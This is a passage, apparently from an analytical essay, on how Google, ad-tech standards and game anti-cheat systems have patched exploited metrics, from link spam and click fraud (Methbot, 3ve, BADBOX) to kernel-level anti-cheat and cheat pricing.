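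Discounting makes it pointless to send a rival links that Google can detect, but it also weakens the deterrent against buying links. In the example above, the owner who buys 100 links for the shop goes back to making a $100 profit. Google could still take a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer applies to a particular site, but for links handled by software alone, it now had to rely mostly on detection rather than deterrence.

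### SpamBrain and Google's own figures

Google launched SpamBrain, a machine-learning system for detecting spam, in 2018. Google (2022) credited it with identifying nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020. The company also reported that spam on hacked websites had fallen by 70% and gibberish on hosting platforms by 75%, and that more than 99% of searches were free of spam.

The sixfold rise is poor evidence of success, since a detector also finds more spam when there is more of it. The falls in particular kinds of spam are better evidence, but Google doesn't explain in the post how it got any of the figures. The 99% figure depends on what Google calls spam, and Google treats low-quality product reviews as a separate problem in the same post.

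Google has also released updates aimed specifically at links, one in 2021 and another that began on 14 December 2022 and took 29 days to roll out. Its guidance on spam updates warns site owners that fixing a site after a link update may not help, because once Google discounts a link, the site permanently loses the benefit of that link.

Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* calls the work a "never-ending battle" and reports that the company was discovering more than 25 billion spammy pages a day. Human reviewers look at the spam that the software missed and use it to improve detection. This process can keep exploits at a tolerable rate, but it always starts after an exploit has already worked.

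### Content farms and product reviews

A page can also rank well because its text matches what people type. Content farms exploited this by publishing huge numbers of cheap articles on popular searches. Google responded in 2011 with Panda, which lowered the rankings of low-quality sites and significantly changed about 12% of queries, according to its Penguin announcement. The trade press had counted 23 Panda updates by the end of 2012, 14 of them that year. Most of the 14 were data refreshes, and none with a published figure affected more than 2.4% of queries.

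Google's next large target was product reviews. Many reviewers earn a commission when a reader follows an "affiliate" link to a shop and buys something, so a high ranking brings them income. Google complained in 2022 that many reviews were product descriptions rewritten by people who had never handled the product. It had made two substantial changes against such reviews in 2021, and it kept releasing review updates until November 2023.

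The best outside evidence on Google's patches comes from this period. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Startpage (which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They saved the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023, and analysed 6.6 million results. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that time.

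For comparison, the researchers used ChatNoir, a simple search engine built for research that spammers have no reason to target. Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Google's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's, compared with 18% of ChatNoir's. In a large general collection of web pages, the share was 2.35%. ChatNoir also returned fewer reviews of any kind, so the difference isn't entirely due to spam. When the researchers sorted the most frequent websites by hand, they classed 9% of Google's as outright spam, compared with 23% of Bing's and 31% of DuckDuckGo's. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text.

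Spam sites usually vanished from Google's results immediately after an update or within two weeks. Affiliate pages then slowly recovered until the next update. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of Google's updates "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived", but they don't say how many days it lasted, and their fortnightly samples could not have shown this precisely. The visible drops came after updates in September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023. The gaps between these updates, about five months and then seven weeks, roughly indicate how long pages had to recover.

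The first of those drops was the largest, and its cause is uncertain. The researchers attribute it to an August update against unhelpful content and a September update on product reviews. But they collected no data between 24 August and 26 October, and Google's public list of ranking updates also includes a core update and a spam update in that period, so any of the four could have contributed.

Spammers did not fully recover their place in Google's results, which held less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. Bing improved even more between February and August 2023, when the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%. Over the same year, the text of the results became more repetitive on all the search engines. This suggests the engines had reduced affiliate spam without improving the quality of the pages, although repetitive wording is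 only a rough measure of quality.

Google told Gizmodo that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect the quality of Search for the billions of queries it handles. The objection is fair, since Bevendorff and colleagues chose reviews because they considered them especially vulnerable.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites in Google's results. Yet on average, only 36% of the pages that Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still there in March 2024. Quality may have improved for some kinds of search without much change in the overall average.

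*Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted advertisements for illegal goods and services that spammers had inserted into search results through reputable websites. Between November 2022 and November 2023, the total on Google fell by about a quarter, from 6.9 million to 5.1 million, but the number of distinct seller contact details in the advertisements rose by more than half. On Bing, the total fell from 458,710 to 672 over the same period.

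### Rented reputations and the European dispute

Bevendorff and colleagues also noticed that most new entrants to the top results seemed to be magazines with a separate, low-quality review section, which benefited from the magazine's existing reputation. A few spam sites benefited in the same way from the reputation of domains that had probably been sold or hijacked.

In March 2024 Google introduced three spam policies. The policy on expired domains bars buying a lapsed web address to exploit its old standing. The policy on site reputation bars placing outside material on an established site so that it inherits the site's ranking, a practice known as "parasite SEO". The third policy bars mass-produced pages, whether people or machines write them. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate*, Google began enforcing the site reputation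 policy by manual action in May 2024, and Forbes withdrew its directory of shopping coupons.

The first version exempted material that the publisher closely supervised. It was hard to judge how much supervision was enough, and in November 2024 Google removed the exemption. Such material could then break the rule even if the publisher's own editors worked on it.

Publishers objected that sponsored articles and affiliate reviews were ordinary sources of income. The Current reported that ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European authorities in April 2025. On 13 November the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest technology companies. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", as quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's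 anti-spam policy* (2025). Google called the investigation misguided. A German court had already dismissed a similar challenge and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

Google nevertheless gave way, and from 30 August 2026 its manual actions under the policy no longer affect what users see in the European Union, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. A breach of the Act could have brought a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the end of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google still maintained that parasite SEO deceives its users.

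After the change, Google's ranking systems may still assess a coupon section separately from the newspaper that hosts it, so the section may not inherit the newspaper's standing. Google made a similar change for links in 2016, when it replaced a penalty with a loss of unearned credit, but this time a regulator forced the decision. The manual penalties continue outside Europe, so the same page can now rank differently in Berlin and Boston.

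### Spam aimed at AI answers

Google now places AI-written answers, which draw on web pages, above or in place of its list of links. A company no longer needs readers to visit its page if the answer repeats what the page says. One way to influence these answers is to publish a list of the "best" products in a category with the company's own product at the top.

Google extended its spam policy to cover AI answers in May 2026, according to Corbeels (2026) in *Google AI Spam Policy*. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, says the rule is hard to enforce and cites a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation is difficult to stop at its source.

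Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports the search consultant's results for 100 business software searches. Citations of self-ranking lists in Google's AI answers had fallen by 38%. When an answer did cite such a list, its recommendations left out the company that wrote the list 83% of the time.

The exploit failed more often than it worked. But a 17% success rate could still be worthwhile for a page that takes little effort to write, and the figure doesn't show how often Google would have recommended those companies without the lists. Ray also sells advice to sites that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

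AI has made it cheaper to mass-produce pages, an old exploit. In *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, Montti (2026) relays reports that the August 2026 spam update mainly hit sites that generated pages in bulk with AI. Google had released its first Panda update fifteen years earlier in response to content farms.

### Counting the updates

The table combines Search Engine Journal's list for the early families with Google's own list of ranking updates for the later ones.

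| Family | Main subject | Period | Announced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Low-quality content | 2011 to 2012 | 23 |
| Penguin | Keyword stuffing and link schemes | 2012 | 3 |
| Link spam | Unnatural links | November 2021 to August 2026 | 1 |
| Other spam | Spam in general | November 2021 to August 2026 | 10 |
| Reviews | Poor product reviews | November 2021 to August 2026 | 7 |
| Helpful content | Unhelpful pages | November 2021 to August 2026 | 3 |
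| Core | Ranking as a whole | November 2021 to August 2026 | 16 |

These counts cover announcements, so they don't measure how much spam there was or how much an update removed. Many Panda entries are refreshes, which apply an existing patch to new data. By contrast, when Penguin began to run continuously in 2016, Google said it would stop commenting on refreshes, so the count stopped while the patching continued. Google's current list also omits the 2021 link spam update, which came before the list's first entry.

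The rule used for Facebook gives a smaller total of at least 13 rounds between 2005 and 2026. Four concern links: nofollow, Penguin's action against link schemes, and the link spam updates of 2021 and 2022. Another four are Panda, Penguin's action against keyword stuffing, a 2012 update against poor sites named after popular searches, and the long series of review updates, counted as one. The remaining five are the three policies of March 2024, the tightening that November, and the extension to AI answers. The total excludes the disavow tool and the 2016 version of Penguin, because Google did not tie either to one exploit, and the general spam updates, because Google rarely names their targets.

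Google announced one spam update in 2025 and four in 2026, and the gaps between the 2026 start dates shrank from 92 days to 55 and then 37. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days* that the last update took nearly 14 days to complete, longer than any of the other three. The shorter gaps could mean that either spammers or Google are adapting more quickly.

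Outsiders may now find it harder to study Google's results. Since September 2026 Google has reportedly been altering the results it serves to programs that it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing the sites they track with social media and forum pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press estimates that this affects 8% of one tracker's pages and between 5% and 20% at other providers. Bevendorff and colleagues collected their results automatically, and anyone repeating their study today would have to check that the results were the ones people see.

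## Invalid clicks and fake ad traffic

Google also sells ads beside its search results, and most advertisers pay per click. They hope the person clicking will become a customer, but a rival or a computer program can click on an ad too.

In February 2005 an Arkansas gift shop and another company sued Google, Yahoo and others for charging for clicks that did not come from consumers (Boulton, 2006, *Gift Shop Takes Google For $90M*). Google agreed to settle for $90 million and to let an outside expert examine its defences. The expert, New York University information systems professor Alexander Tuzhilin, reported his findings in 2006. *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* describes in unusual detail how a company patches a metric that it also earns money from.

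### Who gains from a false click

Under pay-per-view, the simplest form of online advertising, advertisers pay a set price for every thousand times an ad appears, whether or not anyone looks at it. Under pay-per-click they pay only for clicks, and under pay-per-action only when the visitor then does something useful, such as buying the product. Google sold ads by the view from 2000 and added pay-per-click in February 2002. In March 2003 it launched AdSense, which places Google's ads on other people's websites and gives the owners a share of the income.

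AdSense gave website owners, known as publishers, a reason to click on the ads on their own pages or pay others to do it. Tuzhilin found that small self-service publishers, such as bloggers, were responsible for most invalid clicks. Advertisers had a reason to click on competitors' ads to hurt them. In his example, an accounting firm will pay up to $10 a click for searches on "tax return" and limits its spending to $100 a day. If each click costs the full $10, a rival can use up the firm's budget with ten clicks. The firm's ad then disappears for the rest of the day, and the rival's ad may move up the page and cost less per click.

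Paying per action makes fraud harder when the action is a purchase, since a fake purchase costs the fraudster money. But a fraudster can fill in a form or add a product to a shopping basket for free.

The parties also differ in what they know and what they want to find. An advertiser wants to catch every false click and can see what visitors do on its own site, but not elsewhere. Google sees clicks across its whole network but often doesn't know whether a click led to a sale, because many advertisers don't share that information. Google also loses revenue on every click it rejects, though Tuzhilin judged this loss small compared with what Google would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. A dishonest publisher wants no detection, while an honest one may need protection from rivals who click on its ads to get it expelled.

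### Google's filters and the double click

Google removed invalid clicks in layers. Software first discarded unreadable records and test clicks by Google's staff. Filters then applied mostly simple rules to each click soon after it happened, and Google did not charge advertisers for clicks the filters caught. Slower programs searched for suspicious patterns over longer periods, and about two dozen people investigated cases by hand.

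Google began pay-per-click advertising with three filters and added no more for about a year and a half. It added two in the summer of 2003, one in January 2004 and several around the winter and spring of 2005, after more sophisticated attacks had got past the existing ones. At the end of 2005 it introduced alerts that notified investigators of more complex patterns. One later alert detected loosely coordinated clicks against an advertiser from many internet addresses, which the filters had missed. These dates are based largely on staff recollections, and nobody Tuzhilin interviewed had worked on click fraud at Google in 2002.

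The double click was the most expensive case for Google. Many people double-clicked on ads out of habit, because older versions of Windows often required it. Google had always ignored the third and later clicks, but until March 2005 it charged for the second. Tuzhilin considered the second click plainly invalid, because nobody can reconsider a purchase in a fraction of a second. He could not see why Google took so long to stop charging for it. Managers discussed the financial effect before approving the change, which cost the company a "noticeable" amount of revenue.

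Even this rule needs an arbitrary cut-off. A second click after a quarter of a second can't be genuine, while one after ten seconds can be, because the person may have gone back to compare products. The idea of a valid click doesn't determine whether the limit should be half a second or a full second. Other filters had similar thresholds, and looser ones meant more revenue for Google. Tuzhilin concluded that engineers set them without pressure from the business side, apart from the double-click decision and a request to re-examine a block on an important customer's address.

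### Why Google kept its rules secret

Whether a click is valid depends on why the person clicked, and software can't observe that. Google therefore classified a click as invalid if it broke a rule or departed far enough from normal behaviour. Publishing the rules would have let fraudsters adjust their clicks to pass, but keeping them secret meant advertisers could not check what they were paying for. Tuzhilin called this the "Fundamental Problem" of pay-per-click. At the time, advertisers could see daily totals of invalid clicks but could not find out how Google had classified a particular click. Tuzhilin thought independent auditors could help, but they would also lack a definition that software could apply.

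For the same reason, nobody could measure the true rate of invalid clicks, and Tuzhilin called the published estimates "guesstimates at best". In an extreme case from the lawsuit, a group of California lawyers said that the $90 million settlement covered only 0.5% of the damages, which implies damages of $18 billion. In *Independent report on invalid clicks released*, Cutts quotes an objection in a court document that this was more than Google's total revenue since its founding.

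Google had only indirect evidence that its filters worked. Earlier filters had already caught 97–98% of the clicks that one new filter flagged. So the filters overlapped, but they could all have been missing the same attacks. Complaints from advertisers had risen sharply since late 2004, while refunds had barely changed. This could mean either that the filters had improved or that worried advertisers were reporting more false alarms.

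Comparing sales is more informative because it measures the target itself. Per advertising dollar, partner websites produced nearly as many purchases and other useful actions as Google's own site, where invalid clicks were much less common. If many false clicks had been getting through on the partner sites, advertisers should have got noticeably less for their money. But the figures came from Google, and the report does not print them.

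Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable and that the problem was "under control" by the end of 2005, although the evidence would not have satisfied him as a scientist. He described the filters as stable only against the attacks of the time. He thought they worked because most attacks were simple, and that more varied attacks could defeat them.

### False names in Methbot and 3ve

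The large frauds of the following decade mostly faked views instead of clicks. Many ads sell in automated auctions that run while a page loads. The seller sends a bid request, a message that names the website and describes the viewer, and advertisers' software decides what to offer. Advertisers pay more to appear on a well-known newspaper's site than on an obscure one, so a fraudster can earn more by giving a false website name.

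The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018) describes two ad fraud operations. The first, Methbot, ran from September 2014 to December 2016 on more than 1,900 rented servers. Programs on the servers loaded ads on fabricated pages that carried the names of more than 5,000 real web domains. To pass as people, they moved a fake mouse, stopped videos midway and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. The group also leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and falsely registered them as home connections, because requests from a commercial data centre would have looked suspicious.

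3ve, which ran from December 2015 to October 2018, used real home and office internet connections. Its operators had access to more than 1.7 million computers infected with malware, and loaded ads in browser windows hidden from the owners. To avoid detection, they also checked whether security companies had flagged a computer for fraud. Prosecutors alleged that one defendant, Sergey Ovsyannikov, had helped run both schemes.

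Prosecutors put advertisers' losses at more than $7 million for Methbot and more than $29 million for 3ve. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* gives a far higher figure for Methbot, reporting that the group could sell $3 million to $5 million of ads a day. At $3 million a day, the group would have reached the prosecutors' total in less than three days, yet the scheme ran for more than two years. The daily figure may describe a short peak, or sales that investigators could not prove.

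### What ads.txt closed

In May 2017 the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, introduced ads.txt, a patch against sellers who misstate which website their ad space is on. Bashir, Arshad and colleagues explain in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* that it lets buyers check who may sell a site's ad space. The publisher puts a public text file, also called ads.txt, on its website. Each line names an advertising company and an account number, and marks the account as a direct seller or a reseller. If a bid request offers space on a newspaper's site from an account that is not in the newspaper's file, the buyer can reject it.

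This is a structural patch. Methbot's operators had made their programs imitate people closely, but that doesn't help an account that has no right to sell ads on the page. Honest publishers also had a reason to take part, because fraudsters were selling counterfeits of their ad space.

Publishers adopted ads.txt quickly. cur.at's *State of Ads.txt Adoption* (2017) examined the 10,000 most visited websites and found that the share of ad-selling sites with an ads.txt file rose from 12.8% to 44% in about six weeks. Olejnik's *Enhancing user transparency in online ads ecosystem with site self-disclosures* found files on 18.1% of the 100,000 most popular sites. That share is lower partly because the sample includes less popular sites and sites that sell no ads.

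AdExchanger reports that Google and White Ops, a fraud detection company, estimated that ads.txt could have stopped 80% of 3ve's bid requests in early 2018 if buyers had checked the files. Both companies had an interest in the subject. As publishers adopted ads.txt, 3ve's operators reacted to the patch by switching to the names of smaller and less familiar websites, and there was some evidence that they also moved into phone apps.

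Ads.txt could stop programs from impersonating a publisher's site, but only if the site had posted a file. It did not stop publishers from sending fake visitors to their own sites, because the site's name and the seller were both genuine.

### Resellers and seller disclosure

Reseller entries created another weakness. Suppose a newspaper authorises a reseller that also buys ad space from hundreds of other companies. If one of those companies sells the reseller fake space under the newspaper's name, the offer passes the check because the reseller's account number is in the newspaper's file. Buyers can use the file to verify the current seller, but not where that seller got the space.

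The trade body added two standards that let buyers trace the rest of the chain. As *Before & After* (2024) explains, advertising companies publish a file called sellers.json that lists their approved sellers and whether each owns or resells its ad space. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes the other, the supply chain object, a field in the bid request where every company that handles the sale adds its details. A buyer can then check the chain against both kinds of file before bidding.

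The comparison works only if the files are accurate. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) compared publishers' files with networks' files and found more than 26,000 account numbers, issued by 421 advertising networks, that were listed as a direct seller in one and a reseller in the other. One website, mangaread.org, had declared the wrong type for 681 accounts. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) describes other faults, including publishers listing account numbers that were missing from the network's file, and concludes that buyers could not yet verify the whole chain.

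Some of these mismatches are honest mistakes, which are easy to make because publishers often have to list many accounts. These mistakes help fraudsters, because a buyer who tolerates mismatches to avoid turning away honest websites will also let some false sellers through. The 2024 study on vulnerability notifications adds that adoption of the standards was fairly low and enforcement was too weak for them to prevent this kind of fraud on their own.

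### Phone apps and television boxes

The move into apps led to another patch in March 2019, a version of the standard called app-ads.txt that also covers apps on internet-connected televisions. Jacobson and Arlegui (2019) announced Google's support that August in *Support for app-ads.txt to protect your app revenue and brand*. Pixalate (2019), a company that sells fraud detection, reported 63% more invalid traffic on apps without the file. The file may not have caused all of that difference, since developers who adopt new standards early are probably more careful in other ways too.

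Television ads now attract fraud on a large scale. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) describes an operation that ran mainly on cheap streaming boxes. The boxes played ads in a window the owner never saw, while the bid requests named well-known streaming apps that were not running on the device. HUMAN, the detection company that disrupted the operation in November 2026, estimated that the operation at its peak supplied more than 4% of the connected-television traffic HUMAN observed.

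The real apps' app-ads.txt files, where they existed, did not list the false sellers, so a buyer who checked could have rejected those requests. This part of the fraud therefore exploited missing files and missing checks more than a flaw in the standard. The traffic had other suspicious features, such as a few cheap device models sending nearly all the requests for one group of apps.

Some of the fraud did not require a television. In server-side ad insertion, a server adds ads to a video before streaming it, so the advertiser's software may communicate only with that server and never with the viewer's device. ThreatRoundup (2026), a security news site, reports that the operators sent fake server-side insertion requests for ads that no device played.

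Another network, XCPE, came from Videostrong, a maker of Android boxes. Google concluded that Videostrong had deliberately built secret access into the boxes and sold it to criminal groups, according to *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the groups' software showed no ad but sent the signals that normally confirm one has appeared. Videostrong had passed Google's certification tests by loading the malicious code only after a box first started up, and Google has since changed its review process. Google did not say which advertisers or ad networks had paid for the traffic.

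### Whether the fraud fell

The table lists the main operations with the best available measure of each one's size.

| Operation | Period | Reported scale | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methbot | September 2014 to December 2016 | More than $7 million in losses | US prosecutors |
| 3ve | December 2015 to October 2018 | More than $29 million in losses | US prosecutors |
| BADBOX | Found in 2023 | More than 74,000 devices | HUMAN |
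| BADBOX 2.0 | 2025 | More than 10 million devices | Zorz |
| BADBOX 3.0 | Disrupted in November 2026 | About 40 billion bid requests a day at its peak | HUMAN |
| XCPE | Disrupted in late October 2026 | More than 1.3 million devices | Google |

These figures suggest growth but don't prove it, because they count different things and cover only detected operations. A bid request is only an offer of ad space, so 40 billion requests do not mean 40 billion paid ads. HUMAN sells protection against this kind of fraud and benefits from large numbers. Prosecutors report what they expect to prove in court, so their figures are probably too low.

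Nobody appears to have published repeated estimates of the overall fraud rate using the same method, so it is impossible to say whether advertisers now lose a larger or smaller share of their money than in 2006.

There is better evidence that fraud has moved. After publishers adopted ads.txt, 3ve's operators changed the websites they imitated, and the largest recent operations used televisions. KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), from a marketing blog, reports that among audited advertisers, the share of spending that went to websites that exist mainly to show ads fell from 15% to under 1%. However, the number of these sites grew, and fraud moved to connected televisions. Audited advertisers are probably more careful than most, so others may not have improved as much.

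The counting rule used for Facebook and Google Search gives at least five rounds between 2005 and 2026: the double-click filter, the alert for coordinated clicks, ads.txt, app-ads.txt and the change to Google's certification of Android devices. Double clicks count, even though most people made them by accident, because they raised the advertiser's bill without bringing a customer. The total omits most of Google's early filters because the company did not reveal which exploits they closed. It also omits the later seller-disclosure standards, which the trade body presented as general improvements in transparency.

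### Refunds, arrests and takedowns

Some remedies for ad fraud also don't require changing the metric. If Google discovers after billing that a click was invalid, it can credit the advertiser. When it expels a publisher from AdSense, it credits advertisers for all clicks on the publisher's site over a certain period, including valid ones. Tuzhilin considered it reasonable for Google to repair its filters after an attack because Google could undo most of the harm with money. He thought the same approach would be unacceptable for viruses or terrorism, where the harm is irreversible.

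A refund helps the advertiser but doesn't punish the fraudster, who may already have the money. Google therefore tried to investigate suspicious publishers before paying them.

Criminal prosecution can recover some of the profit and make fraud riskier. A jury in Brooklyn convicted Aleksandr Zhukov, who led Methbot, and in November 2021 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* reports that he also had to forfeit $3.8 million, a little over half of what the scheme took. But prosecutors have to catch people first, and when they announced the Methbot and 3ve charges in 2018, police had arrested three of the eight defendants. Google's July 2025 lawsuit over BADBOX 2.0 was against 25 unnamed people or organisations in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

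Companies can also seize the servers that control infected devices. Google expected its action against XCPE to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices infected by related software. But the owners of these networks can often replace what they lose. Many also run residential proxies, which rent out people's home internet connections without their knowledge. Google has observed that when one of these businesses loses devices, it buys capacity from competitors. HUMAN's researchers believe that a proxy network exposed during the BADBOX 2.0 investigation was operating again in BADBOX 3.0 under a new name.

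## Cheating and anti-cheat software in online games

Players knowingly install game cheats on their own computers and often pay for them, whereas BADBOX ran on television boxes without their owners' knowledge. Competitive online games give each player a rank, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The rank is the metric, and the target is the player's skill. Games also use ranks to match players of similar ability, so one person's false rank spoils other people's games.

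Some players raise their rank without cheat software by letting a better player use their account. Riot Games, which makes Valorant and League of Legends, has punished 296,416 accounts for rank manipulation, according to Out of Games' *Riot's Vanguard Anti-Boost Hits VALORANT as 296K Accounts Punished for Rank Manipulation*. But most anti-cheat effort goes into fighting cheat software. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Birmingham, describes the two main kinds of cheat in shooting games. One shows opponents through walls, and the other, the aimbot, aims the player's gun.

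### Why the player's computer is hard to trust

A shooting game has to draw opponents the moment they come into view, so it usually stores their positions in the computer's memory beforehand, where a cheat can read them. Windows gives each ordinary program its own area of memory and restricts its access to other programs' areas. The kernel, the core of the operating system, and the drivers that run inside it have far fewer restrictions.

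An anti-cheat program looks for cheats on a machine that the cheater controls. The cheater decides what else runs on it, what loads first and what hardware to plug in. An AI benchmark's grader can run on a separate machine, but in ordinary play the game has to run on the player's own machine.

### Signature scanning and delayed bans

Signature scanning detects cheats by comparing programs on the player's computer with patterns from known cheats. Cheat sellers respond by changing their code, and the anti-cheat team then needs a new pattern. When a scan finds a cheat, the company usually bans the account. Many companies also record the serial numbers of the computer's parts to recognise a banned player who returns with a new account.

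A cheat's developer can also learn from a ban that the cheat has been detected. Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that Riot's anti-cheat system, Vanguard, often recognises a cheater at once, but Riot deliberately delays the ban. If bans came immediately, a developer could alter the cheat, try it on a new account and repeat until no ban followed.

Suppose a developer has eight versions of a cheat and only one gets past the detector. Testing them in turn takes a working day if bans arrive within an hour, but up to 16 weeks if bans arrive after two weeks, and by then Riot has probably changed the detector. Companies often issue delayed bans in waves. *No Crying Foul* (Lilly, 2026) describes a wave of permanent bans in the basketball game NBA 2K27 in September 2026.

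Other players lose matches while the company waits to ban a cheater. Koskinas, in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* (January 2025), reported that the median Valorant cheater in 2024 completed six games before being caught. Riot decided to return rank points lost to cheaters, much as Google refunds advertisers for false clicks. Koskinas also wrote that frequent bans lead cheaters to cheat as blatantly as they can in the few games they have, because they expect to lose the account soon.

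Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, sometimes handicaps cheaters instead of banning them immediately. Its anti-cheat system, Ricochet, can make their weapons disappear or their cars explode. According to company figures reported by PC Gamer, Activision "disrupted" more than 55,000 cheaters this way in August 2025.

### Kernel drivers and start-up checks

Anti-cheat developers moved their software into the kernel, where it could inspect every ordinary program. Cheat developers followed, often by exploiting flaws in legitimate drivers. Anti-cheat systems began to block the flawed drivers, but most started only when the game did, so a cheat could load first and hide. Riot's Vanguard, launched with Valorant in 2020, therefore loaded its driver whenever Windows started. A year and a half later, Riot said that players were reporting cheating at the lowest rate so far, according to PC Gamer's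 *Valorant cheating 'at an all-time low'*. These reports measure how often players suspect cheating, which can differ from how often they encounter it.

Some cheaters then moved to hardware. A direct memory access (DMA) card plugs into the computer and reads the game's memory without going through the processor or Windows. A full set-up can cost more than $1,000. Newer computers have a component called an IOMMU that limits which parts of memory such devices can reach. Chavez notes that games consoles also have one, and that DMA cheating hardly exists on them.

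In December 2025 Mohamed, of Riot's anti-cheat team, announced that this protection had a gap. Some motherboards reported that it was on when it had not started properly, which gave a DMA card a few seconds to insert code before Windows loaded. An advisory by Sarvepalli for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of security flaws, credits two Riot employees with the discovery. The manufacturers issued firmware updates, and Riot began to require them from players whose systems looked suspicious. Mohamed wrote that the flaw, if left unfixed, would have defeated every existing defence against DMA cheats, including other companies'. Five months later another Vanguard update disabled cheating hardware that cost about $6,000, according to GameRiv's *VALORANT Vanguard Update Turns Expensive Cheating Hardware Into “$6K Paperweights”*.

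Activision introduced start-up checks for all PC players in stages, using Secure Boot and TPM 2.0. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) explains that Secure Boot allows only trusted software to load when Windows starts, while TPM 2.0, a security component in the processor or on the motherboard, verifies that nobody has tampered with the start-up process. A check that runs only on the player's computer can wrongly report that the computer is secure, so Call of Duty uses Microsoft's servers to verify the result.

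Kicevski (2025) reported Activision's figures for an early test of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 in October 2025. The company said it had blocked 97% of cheaters at sign-in and that fewer than 1% of cheating attempts reached a match. Both percentages are based only on the cheating Activision knew about.

### Analysing play on the server

The company can also look for cheating in the match records on its own servers. Collins and colleagues cite reports that Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike, has used machine learning for this since 2017, at first against "spinbots", which whirl a character around while it shoots. Players cannot switch off or inspect these detectors, but the detectors have to infer cheating from behaviour, and many aimbots now imitate a person's aim instead of snapping to the target.

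*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) found that the best research results often depend on large sets of labelled gameplay data and on cheats whose behaviour stays the same. Smaller studios often lack such data. Riot had none when it prepared Valorant for consoles, where the main exploit is a device that disguises a mouse and keyboard as a controller. This gives the player a mouse's precision as well as the game's aiming help for controllers. Riot's staff cheated in their own practice matches to produce examples. Riot issued the first bans within hours of the test launch in June 2024, and cheaters were adapting by that weekend.

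### The price of a working cheat

Collins and colleagues tested the anti-cheat defences of 11 shooting games in late 2023. They wrote 14 small experiments, each reproducing one technique used to cheat or to return after a ban, such as altering a game file or inserting code into the running game. They ran each experiment in the game's menu and during matches, and recorded whether the anti-cheat system blocked the attempt, crashed the game, banned the account or did nothing. They ranked the games by how much the defences caught and how severely they responded, then converted the ranks to scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

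The researchers also collected cheat prices from 21 websites. For 37 days they recorded whether sellers on nine sites listed their cheats as working.

| Game | Rank of its defences | Average time cheats worked |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | 50% |
| Fortnite | 2 | 69.8% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 9 (tied) | 86.2% |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | 98% |

Cheats cost more for games with stronger defences, with a correlation of 0.948 between a game's defence score and the average price of its cheats (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Cheats for these games were also down more often, with a correlation of −0.765 between the defence score and the time cheats worked. A game's popularity was almost uncorrelated with cheat price (−0.101), which makes it less likely that high prices simply reflected high demand.

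With only eleven games in the sample, a standard calculation shows that the true correlation with working time could be anywhere between about −0.3 and −0.9. Sellers also have a reason to overstate how often their products work. The experiments did not test signature scanning for commercial cheats or server-side analysis, so Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), which protects Counter-Strike 2, may be stronger than its rank suggests.

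Kernel access did not guarantee a good score. Warzone's Ricochet had it but still missed all the experiments that involved the kernel, while Overwatch 2 ranked higher without it. Apex Legends, which used the third-party system Easy Anti-Cheat, ranked seventh, and Battlefield 2042, which used its publisher EA's own system, ranked third. EA scheduled Apex Legends to switch to an EA system on 29 September 2026, according to Kicevski's *Apex Legends Will Move PC Anti-Cheat to EA Javelin Anticheat* (2026).

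Cheat prices are easier to interpret than ban counts. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* article on Ricochet reports more than 263,000 bans in part of 2026, but that figure, like Google's count of spam sites, could reflect either more cheating or better detection. If each new version of a cheat takes more work and stops working sooner, the seller has to raise the price or give up, and some customers will decide that cheating isn't worth the money. A defence can therefore improve for years while some cheating continues.

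Downtime raises the real price of a cheat further. Suppose one cheat costs $20 a month and works 86% of the time, while another costs $100 a month and works half the time. A full month of working use costs about $23 for the first and $200 for the second. This comparison is fair only if both cheats do the same things. Lawsuits against sellers can also raise prices without any improvement in the anti-cheat software.

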